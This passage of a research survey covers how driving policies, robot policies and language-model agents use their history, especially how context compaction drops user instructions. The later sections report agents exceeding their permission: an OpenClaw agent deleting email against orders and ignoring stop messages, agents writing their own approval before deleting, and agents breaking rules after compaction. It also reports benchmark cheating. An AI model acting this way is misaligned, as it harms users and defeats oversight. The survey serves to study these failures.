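The effect also depends on how the policy is trained. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners with and without ego status in simulated driving. Adding ego status lowered the score of an imitation-trained Transformer from 61.3 to 54.8, and that of a simpler imitation-trained network from 54.9 to 53.6. When the simpler network was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, adding ego status raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4. This is likely because reinforcement learning exposes the policy to the results of its own actions, so a policy that keeps accelerating towards a stopped car will crash and lose reward.

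Other designers restrict where ego status enters the network. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes a planner with two branches, one of which plans from the surroundings alone. This reduces the planner's reliance on the shortcut, but the planner still needs the other branch because a car's stopping distance depends on its speed.

### A 2026 driving model that brakes too late

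Recent models still rely on past motion. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, which receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and plans the next 6.4 seconds. They placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane in the CARLA simulator, and 58% of the planned routes ran into them. The model had registered the obstacles, since a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from its encoding of the images whether one was there (AUROC 0.998).

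To find out what the plans depended on, Cercola and colleagues removed or replaced one input at a time in recorded scenes. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned movement along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Replacing the written reasoning changed it less than blanking the cameras did. In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the average planned distance changed by only 0.4 metres.

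The factor of ten overstates the problem somewhat. How far a car travels in 6.4 seconds depends mostly on its speed, so even a perfect planner would make large errors without knowing the speed. The tests with obstacles are better evidence because the car had to brake. In a closed-loop simulation, Cercola and colleagues stopped the vehicle ahead in 24 scenes. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second on average and still hit the vehicle in 13 of them.

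Cercola and colleagues then adjusted the model's plans during generation to push each one away from the obstacle's exact position. Collisions in the 24 scenes fell to zero, so the model was capable of planning a stop. This remedy makes the model less independent of other systems, because something has to locate the obstacle. In CARLA, the model's own image encoding was nearly good enough for this, but they don't claim that it would work as well in other visual conditions. They also didn't retrain the model with less history, so it's unknown whether that would make it drive better.

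### Robots with longer memories

Recent work on robot arms is more encouraging about long histories. Many of these robots use *diffusion policies*, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a robot's last action predicts its next one. For older policies that output an action directly, the last action predicted the next better than it did in the human demonstrations, as the copycat problem would suggest. For diffusion policies, this link was much weaker. Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies make too little use of past actions, although jerky movements could also weaken the link.

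Torne and colleagues' remedy, *past-token prediction*, is almost the opposite of hiding the last action. The policy has to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, so it can't discard the past ones. When it runs, it can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose past part best matches what the robot did. On four real tasks that require memory, the average success rate was 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies given history without this training almost always failed on three of the four. The method slows the robot's decisions. To compensate, the robot skips some past frames and carries out several actions before it looks again, which makes it slower to react.

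Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *BPP* that the method helps only on some tasks. The table shows success rates on a real two-armed robot.

| Task | Current frame | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Key events only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Scoop marshmallows twice | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
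| Rebuild a stacked puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Past actions help little if they don't show what happened. A robot pulls back from a drawer the same way whether the drawer was empty or it failed to grasp the key. A robot given plain history sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with nothing in its gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

Mark and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to a lack of varied histories in the training data. When a robot misses a scoop, the resulting history may not resemble any demonstration. To test whether better training could solve this, they trained a policy to output how many buttons it had pressed, which was what it needed to remember. Its counts became more accurate on new demonstrations, but during its own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%.

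One solution is to keep only the current frame and a few frames of important events, such as the opening of a drawer. A vision-language model checks the camera images for these events about once a second. Two attempts with different numbers of missed scoops then look much the same to the policy. But someone has to define the events for each task, and detection takes three to five seconds. A false detection can also make the robot finish too early.

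*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view that plain history usually fails. The researchers trained nearly 200 policies with different networks, amounts of data and history lengths. With a suitable network and the usual amount of data, long histories worked well on many tasks. On a version of the marshmallow task, plain history had a high success rate with 92 past steps and only 100 demonstrations, though on a different robot from Mark's. One common Transformer design did very badly with long histories, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

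With half the usual data, long histories still hurt on several tasks. The robots mostly remembered where an object had come from but handled it badly, which suggests overfitting more than copying. Training one policy on a mixture of short and long histories recovered much of the lost performance. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

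More data therefore seems to help these robots, whereas it made inertia worse in Codevilla's cars. This may be because another hour of ordinary driving adds few moments when the driver has to react, while every demonstration of a short robot task includes the decisions that matter.

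## How language-model agents shorten their history, and what the summaries drop

Unlike a driving policy, which receives a fixed number of past frames, a language-model agent usually starts a task with its whole history and loses parts of it only when the text grows too long.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent as working in a loop. In each turn, the model reads the transcript so far, writes its reasoning and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software around the model, often called a scaffold, then adds the reasoning, the action and the tool's output to the transcript. Tool outputs take up most of the space, about 84% of an average turn for one programming agent.

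Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a context window of 200,000 tokens is full after 100 turns. By then the model has read $2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 100) \approx 10.1$ million tokens, because it rereads the whole history on every turn. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples this total, so a long history takes a lot of computation even before it fills the window.

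Some models now have context windows of a million tokens, but a single run on a long benchmark can produce several hundred thousand, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Most scaffolds shorten the transcript when the window is 90% to 95% full. *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trains programming agents to decide when to shorten it, which improved their results.

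### Ways to shorten a transcript

The simplest method is to drop the oldest turns, which leaves the agent with a stack of recent observations, like the Atari agents. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tested this on AppWorld, where an agent carries out a user's requests in simulated apps. With its full history, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of the tasks. When the scaffold dropped the oldest turns, the agent solved 53.2% and took 30 steps on average instead of 12. Success hardly fell on easy tasks, but it fell from 69.8% to 18.5% on hard ones. When a model-written summary replaced the old turns, the agent solved 76.8% of all tasks. Min and Chen had to set an artificially low context limit, because these transcripts would have fitted into any modern context window.

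*Observation masking* removes only old tool outputs. Lindenbauer and colleagues replaced every output more than ten turns old with a short note that the scaffold had omitted some lines. The agent could still see what it had done and why, and could rerun a command if it needed the output. They compared masking with summaries on 500 programming tasks. The table shows the share solved and the average cost per task.

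| Model | Full history | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

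Masking roughly halved the cost in most cases, and agents solved about as many tasks with it as with summaries. Shortening the history significantly lowered the success rate only in the last row. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 models. Masking slows the transcript's growth but doesn't stop it, because the agent's reasoning and actions keep accumulating.

A summary can keep the length bounded. The scaffold asks a model to summarise the work so far, clears the context and lets the agent continue from the summary. When the window fills again, the model writes a new summary $M_k$ from the previous one and the turns since then, $H_k$:

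$$M_k = C(M_{k-1}, H_k)$$

This update has the same form as the one in a recurrent network, except that the state is ordinary text. If $M_{k-1}$ lacks a fact and nothing in $H_k$ repeats it, the fact is permanently lost.

Summaries grow more slowly than the histories they replace. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four fairly small models summarize histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. Over that range, the summaries grew only about threefold, so their length fell from 48% of the original to 3%. Asking for a "very detailed" summary barely changed this. The same model also wrote noticeably different summaries of the same history on different runs, and the differences tended to be larger for longer histories.

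A scaffold can also save the full transcript to a file and tell the agent where to find it, but the agent has no reason to look there until it realises that something is missing.

### A session before and after

In this invented session, a user wants a web page to load faster. The right-hand column shows what remains after the scaffold replaces the transcript with a summary.

| What happened | What the summary contains |
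|---|---|
| The user asked the agent to speed up the monthly sales report | "Make the monthly sales report load faster" |
| The user told the agent not to change the database tables | **Nothing** |
| The agent measured a loading time of 14 seconds | "The report takes 14 seconds to load" |
| The agent stored the results to avoid recalculating them. The user rejected this because accountants correct the figures during the day, so the agent undid it | **Nothing** |
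| The agent rewrote the query in report.py, and the loading time fell to 6 seconds | "Rewrote the query in report.py" |
| The agent suspected that currency conversion caused the rest of the delay, but did not check | "Currency conversion causes the remaining delay" |

The agent can easily repair some of this. It can open report.py to see the new query, and if it times the page again, it will find that the 14-second figure is out of date. But no file contains the rule about the tables. The rejected attempt also left no trace, because the agent undid it, so aliasing may lead the agent to try it again. The agent's guess about currency conversion now looks like an established fact.

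### What happened to benchmark scores

Salle and colleagues ran the most systematic test of these methods on long tasks, using one scaffold, OpenCode, and three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent reproduces a published machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds an existing program without seeing the source code. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model.

They first varied the threshold at which summarising begins, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Lower thresholds led to more summaries. At 160,000 tokens, the average per run was about 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 15 for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6. At 380,000, all three averaged two or fewer. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely produced enough text to need a summary.

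The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, hardly depended on the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

All the models compacted at the same number of tokens, so window size alone doesn't explain the drop. The number of summaries doesn't either, because GPT-5.4 kept its scores even in runs with 16 or more. Salle and colleagues suggest two explanations that their data can't separate: newer models may write better summaries, or models with longer windows may have had more practice in training at continuing from a summary.

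They then compared five strategies at the lowest threshold. The table shows scores on PaperBench.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by the agent's own model | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus removal of old tool outputs | About the same | About the same |
| The same, plus a file with the full transcript | About the same | 0.24 |
| The same, after removal of older reasoning | 0.43 | About the same |
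| Summary by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with all five strategies. No strategy, including the one that kept the whole transcript on disk, clearly beat the ordinary summary on any benchmark. The individual figures are rough, because Salle and colleagues ran each setup only twice on each of three papers. The results still suggest that a method safe for one model may not be safe for another.

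### The rules go first

A high score doesn't show that the agent still has its instructions. The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, so once the history is summarized, the agent has them only if the summary repeats them.

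The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the scaffold explicitly instructed the summarising model to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. A language model checked the summaries for the rules, and a person checked 110 of them. When the two disagreed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the real losses may be slightly higher.

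Losses build up more slowly than the first summary's loss rate would suggest. That summary lost 31% of the rules. If each later one had lost the same share of the remaining rules, only about 3% would have survived ten summaries, but 36% did. A rule that gets into the first summary may have a good chance of staying in later ones. The average also combines different models. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and lost the most rules, so it probably accounts for many of the later summaries and some of the apparent rise in losses.

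Agents can stop losses from building up by never summarising a summary. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that discards the previous summary each time and goes back to the original text. The method cut costs by up to half on a benchmark of command-line tasks while maintaining or improving performance, but that result doesn't show whether it keeps more rules.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which a user gave instructions along the way. A language model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when the scaffold wrote a summary. The summary preserved 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

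| Kind of instruction | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning if the file is empty | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review after each step | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch the login page | 36.8% |

The exact shares depend on which model judged the summaries. With a second judge from another developer, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. But the choice of judge alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference between what to build and how to work.

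In the ProgramBench runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context, so losing the rules did not start the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to leave the rules out of their summaries, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

### Why files protect progress but not rules

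Salle and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the information is stored. An agent's progress is mostly in its files, which it can reread after a summary, but a rule about how to work exists only in the context. They also suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rule only to continue correctly. They call their benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed, no user adds instructions, and files persist.

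A newer benchmark, *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests the first part of this explanation directly. The researchers collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its size, and let the agent continue from there. The table shows the share of tasks the agent then completed. Results with a summary are averaged over twelve summarising models.

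| What the agent had | Stopped at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Programming, with a summary and its changed files | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Programming, with its changed files only | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Programming, with the original files only | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |

A search agent keeps its findings in the transcript, so a later summary could lose more. A programming agent's files held more finished work over time. At the 25% mark, the files alone were at least as useful as the files plus a summary. Later, adding the summary helped, presumably because the files didn't show which ideas the agent had rejected or what it had planned next.

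The twelve models included newer ones than Salle and colleagues tested. The agent completed 68.5% of all tasks with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, and 59.5% with summaries by GPT-5.6-Sol. The average was 56.7%. The test was harsher than the one Salle and colleagues used, so these results are hard to compare with the much better, nearly unchanged scores in their study. The programming histories were only a few thousand tokens long, so a tenth of one is a few short paragraphs. The agent was also allowed no more actions than the original run had needed, so some attempts might have failed even with the full history.

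Compression can hurt an agent even when the agent can recover the lost information. In AppWorld, an agent can look up again anything it has seen in the apps, but *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that repeated compression still lowered success, more sharply on longer tasks. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that agents took extra steps after compression, apparently to rebuild what they had lost. Most compressions did only mild damage, and a few caused most of the harm.

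### Losing the course of events

The rejected attempt in the sales-report session was part of how the work had evolved. There is much less evidence about losses of this kind than about lost rules, and most of it comes from individual cases or small samples of failed runs.

The most careful study, *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), follows a single decision. A user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, investigated the program and settled on a way to intercept its copy function. The context filled up before the agent had written any code for this. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that intercepting the copy was impossible.

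Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from the moment before the compaction, changing only the compaction method. The agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 runs with the scaffold's default summary. It did so in 24 of 35 runs with a third method, which kept the user's and the agent's messages word for word, shortened the tool calls, and let the agent search the full history.

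Most of the agents that abandoned the plan thought it couldn't work. The original agent had had the same doubt and resolved it. Six of the 15 agents with the full history also raised such doubts again, but they still had the answer in their context. After a compaction, an agent could easily rediscover the doubt by reading the program's code, but didn't always rediscover the answer. In 26 of the 35 default summaries, the summarizing model wrote flatly that the approach was impossible. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which that model hadn't seen.

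With GPT-6.1 Terra in place of Qwen, the agent kept to the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with the word-for-word record, even though it could not search the earlier reasoning. So the problem is not limited to a small model. But the evidence comes from one session, which Woolford and Suzuki chose because it had gone wrong, and Woolford designed the method that did best. They reduced the risk of bias by registering hypotheses in advance and using scorers who didn't know which method each run had used.

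Agents have also repeated failed experiments in practice. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents at Amazon designed and ran machine-learning experiments. In one system, training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) had failed because the model overfitted. The agents tried it at least six times across several runs, although their instructions contained a note not to test it again. They justified such repeats by arguing that the circumstances had changed. Chandran and colleagues blame the limited context window and the lack of a lasting record of failures, but the instructions already contained the warning, so missing text can't be the whole explanation.

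An agent's own account of a failure may not help it choose a different plan. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had got stuck in a puzzle restarted it with a summary of their first attempt. In all 24 summaries, the agent blamed the execution or what it had been able to observe. Fifteen included instructions to resume or retest the failed plan, and none included a different one.

In CompAct-Bench, Chen and colleagues compared failed runs whose summaries lacked critical information with other failed runs. Agents in the first group were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries that presented a tentative idea as a conclusion were more common when the agent gave up or answered too early. These are associations among failures, so they don't show how many failures each kind of error caused.

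Summaries can also contain things that never happened. Min and Chen examined 26,881 entries in summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. By their estimate, up to 67.7% of the open to-dos had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary kept only the instruction to send the list, so the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

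In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry. The tool outputs didn't support 22 of these entries and contradicted three. Agents may also follow unsupported entries in successful runs, so this count doesn't prove that the entries caused the failures. Min and Chen provide better evidence by removing entries without a source, after which the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark.

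The evidence on outdated facts is thinnest. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. When a log came with a one-line summary of the current state, Jev accepted 91% of correct summaries but rejected only 62% of outdated ones. If the summary omitted one of two updates in a log of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens, Jev almost never detected the omission. Jev is a specialised decision model, so a full agent might do better, especially if it can check the facts itself.

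None of these studies tests whether a summary preserves a trend, such as whether the number of failing tests has been rising or falling. A summary that gives only the latest count would leave out the direction of change, as a single blood pressure reading does.

### When the text is there but goes unused

Keeping everything in the context window doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text, and their accuracy can fall as the text grows, even if everything relevant is still there. This is called *long-context degradation*, or context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which accuracy dropped by 14% to 85%. Those measurements are from 2025 or earlier, so they may overstate the problem for current models.

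In one CompAct-Bench search task, writing a summary improved the agent's state because it forced a model to reread the whole history. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had to find the publisher of an article about a literary critic. A quotation that identified the critic appeared in its third round of searches and the article itself in the 22nd, but the agent opened neither result. It went on to consider dozens of other critics and still had no candidate after 145 rounds. When GPT-5.6-Sol summarised this history, it connected the two results, and the agent confirmed the answer in three more actions, compared with another 49 in the original run.

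Combining several facts seems to be harder than finding one. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Jev and similar models were nearly perfect at finding a single record in a log of up to 8,000 tokens. They did worse when they had to combine several updates to work out the current state, as an agent must to follow how a situation has changed.

Agents can also work well with long histories. Woolford and Suzuki's uncompacted agents all kept to the plan, though their contexts typically held almost 300,000 tokens by the end. Min and Chen's agent also did best with its full history. The risk that a current model will overlook something in a long context is therefore not in itself a good reason to summarise early, although cost may be.

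### Checking a summary against what the agent does next

A model that writes a summary has to guess what the agent will need later. If it guesses wrong, there is usually no error message. The agent continues sensibly from the faulty summary, and the mistake shows up only in the final result, if at all. Training doesn't easily solve this. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a reward for finishing the task is only an indirect signal about the summaries, because the effect of each one also depends on many later actions.

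Slipstream detects faulty summaries earlier by letting the agent keep working from the full transcript while another model writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps. A judge model compares the summary with those steps, checking that it fits what the agent is trying to do and contains the facts the agent has just used. If something is missing or wrong, the system corrects the summary before the agent switches to it.

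In one example, an agent had to remove a function from one file and leave another unchanged. After it had finished the first file, a summary misstated the task as removing the function everywhere. An agent that continued from this summary broke the program. With the full transcript, the next step would have been to leave the second file unchanged and start testing. That step contradicts the summary, so a judge could have caught the mistake.

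Chen, Pan and colleagues tested Slipstream on programming and web-search tasks. It raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary summarising. It also cut total time by up to 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary. They used two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, so the gain may be smaller for models that write better summaries.

The check works because most of the errors they observed soon affected the agent's behaviour. On search tasks, all the errors did so within two steps, and on programming tasks 88% did within three. But the judge can detect missing information only if it matters in those few steps. If a user has told the agent to ask before deleting any files, and the next deletion is an hour away, the agent's next three steps will probably look the same whether or not the summary contains the instruction.

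## What agents do after an instruction has dropped out of context

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting her email against her instructions. She was using OpenClaw, the system whose summaries Min and Chen examined. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and told it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to remove everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She had to run to the host computer to stop it.

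Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The same workflow had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This is plausible, but it's her own diagnosis, and she also said she might have missed a file telling the agent to be proactive. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages. Accounts of the damage differ, with Windows Central reporting hundreds of deleted emails and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describing only an attempt to delete them.

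### The same failure in an experiment

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction can cause this. The agent, gpt-oss-120b, worked through an inbox of 460 emails with tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced it with a summary written with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "Continue", which did not approve any deletions.

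The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each one with five different messages, which gave 100 sessions.

| | Before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, with the instruction restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unauthorised deletion | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary still contained the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't (37%). Losing the instruction therefore made a deletion much more likely, but most agents without it still deleted nothing, perhaps because their summaries still described the task as making suggestions. In one session where the agent did delete emails, the summary instead described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

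The 100 sessions came from only 20 separate runs, so these figures are less precise than figures from 100 independent sessions would be. Zero deletions in 20 runs is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 14%.

Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction prevented more than half of the violations. In one of the 13 remaining cases, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The mail software didn't block deletions that the user hadn't approved.

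### How many standing instructions survive

Yue's instruction is a *side constraint*, a standing instruction about how a task may be done. It applies to later turns until the user changes or withdraws it, or its scope ends. The task's goal stays the same if the agent loses the constraint, so the agent can still appear to be making good progress.

Wang and colleagues distinguish constraints on actions (draft emails but don't send them), information (never write my phone number into a file), process (search the web before answering), preferences (use metric units) and output (reply in bullet points). Their test suite, CONPACT, inserts such constraints into long histories of chats, tool use and online research. In the standard test, they added one of 15 constraints to the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens and compacted it. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted history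 still contained the constraint. With 50 histories per scenario, this gave 750 cases for each scenario and method.

The table shows the share of constraints that survived under some of the methods. The "general" prompt is a request for anything that would help continue the task, while OpenClaw's has a section for constraints and preferences. The histories that GPT-5.4-mini summarised were longer, at about 220,000 tokens.

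| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Retention averaged 17% across all methods and scenarios, but GPT-5.4-mini alone averaged 50%, and the other methods averaged 6%.

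Longer histories made losses more likely. In the tool-use scenario, retention was about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so they had less room for each part of a longer history.

Constraints were also more likely to survive compaction if they appeared later in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% survived when placed in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised survival from the first message to 59% but barely changed it for the last. Wang and colleagues suggest that a constraint is more likely to survive if it is close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Users who give their instructions at the start of a task therefore put them where they are most likely to be lost. Repeating a constraint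 in several messages helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

### From a missing instruction to a different choice

An agent might comply with a constraint that is missing from its summary, or ignore one that is there. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the model a request after compaction and two possible responses, only one of which complied with the constraint. For example, suppose the user had asked to see every message before the agent sent it. The later request might be to email Sarah, and the model would choose between showing the user a draft and sending the email.

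A model that has never seen the constraint will still choose the compliant response about half the time. *Effective retention* corrects for this:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{max}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{summary}}$ is the rate at which the model complies with the constraint when given the summary, and $c_{\text{none}}$ is the rate when given a full history that never contained the constraint. The best case, $c_{\text{max}}$, is the rate when the constraint is repeated right after the summary. A score of 1 means compaction preserved the constraint's whole effect on the model's choices, and 0 means it preserved none.

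For tool use with gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, the three rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{60.7 - 46.1}{98.4 - 46.1} \approx 0.28$$

So although the model complied in most cases, the constraint had only 28% of its possible effect.

Compaction was only part of the reason. Even with the full history, including the constraint, the model complied only 65.1% of the time, which is 36% of the possible effect by the same formula. It was already making little use of an instruction from 100,000 tokens earlier.

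Compaction did more damage in a second test, where the model wrote its own replies and tool calls instead of choosing between two responses. The test used six constraints whose violations are easy to recognise. The model complied 73.4% of the time with the full history, 31.8% with the summary, 27.8% when it had never received the constraint, and 99.7% when the constraint appeared right after the summary. If the last two figures represent no effect and full effect, the constraint had about 63% of its full effect before compaction and less than 6% after it.

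### Seven models and nine rules

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each of its nine tasks begins with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. After a stretch of unrelated work, the user asks for something that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's tool call has the forbidden effect.

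The table shows how often each model broke a rule, with 27 runs per cell.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
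| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi did what the rules forbade more often after compaction than when they had never been given the rules. Chen suggests that their summaries made the forbidden request look like a normal part of the task. But the differences were six and three runs out of 27, so they may be due to chance.

### Is the missing rule the cause?

Compaction shortens and rewrites the whole context, so it could make agents break a rule for reasons other than the rule being lost. Three judge models checked whether 81 of the compacted contexts still contained the rule. By majority vote, 18 did, and none of the agents with those contexts broke it. Of the other 63 agents, 40% broke it. However, summaries that keep the rule may also be better in other ways, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

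Chen therefore varied only whether the summary included the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the rule was added back. It also never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not cause the violations. But that context is short for an agent, and the results from CONPACT suggest that length can matter at 100,000 tokens.

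Chen also had three models continue from each other's summaries on five of the tasks, with 15 runs per combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record depended on its own summaries. With either of the other models' summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that writes the summary, not the one that acts. The summarizing model's effect is well supported, but the acting model matters too. With DeepSeek's summaries, for example, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude did.

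A missing rule does harm only if the agent is able to break it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately varied whether the agent's summary included the rule and whether the agent could break it, along with how urgent the task was. The study ran 1,800 simulations with five models in 16 settings, including a mailbox where the agent wasn't allowed to delete messages. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed. When the summary omitted the rule and the forbidden action was possible, agents took that action in 55% of runs in the main experiment and 62% in ten further settings. Neither condition had much effect without the other. Restoring the rule reduced violations to zero, even though the action was still possible.

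Ying and colleagues found no violations when compaction kept the rules, compared with 87% when it omitted them. This is good evidence of what agents do after losing the rules, but because the researchers removed them on purpose, it doesn't show how often summaries lose rules.

### Why local rules suffer most

Compaction affected some of Chen's rules much more than others:

| Forbidden action | Kind of rule | Rise in violations after compaction, in percentage points |
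|---|---|---|
| Write an email in a language other than English | Local | 67 |
| Email someone outside the company | Local | 62 |
| Send a status report by email | Local | 43 |
| Spend more than $100 | Local | 43 |
| Change a database outside the approved region | Local | 33 |
| Delete data from a live database | General | 14 |
| Read a private login key | General | 10 |
| Reveal a customer's social security number | General | 0 |
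| Turn off security logging | General | 0 |

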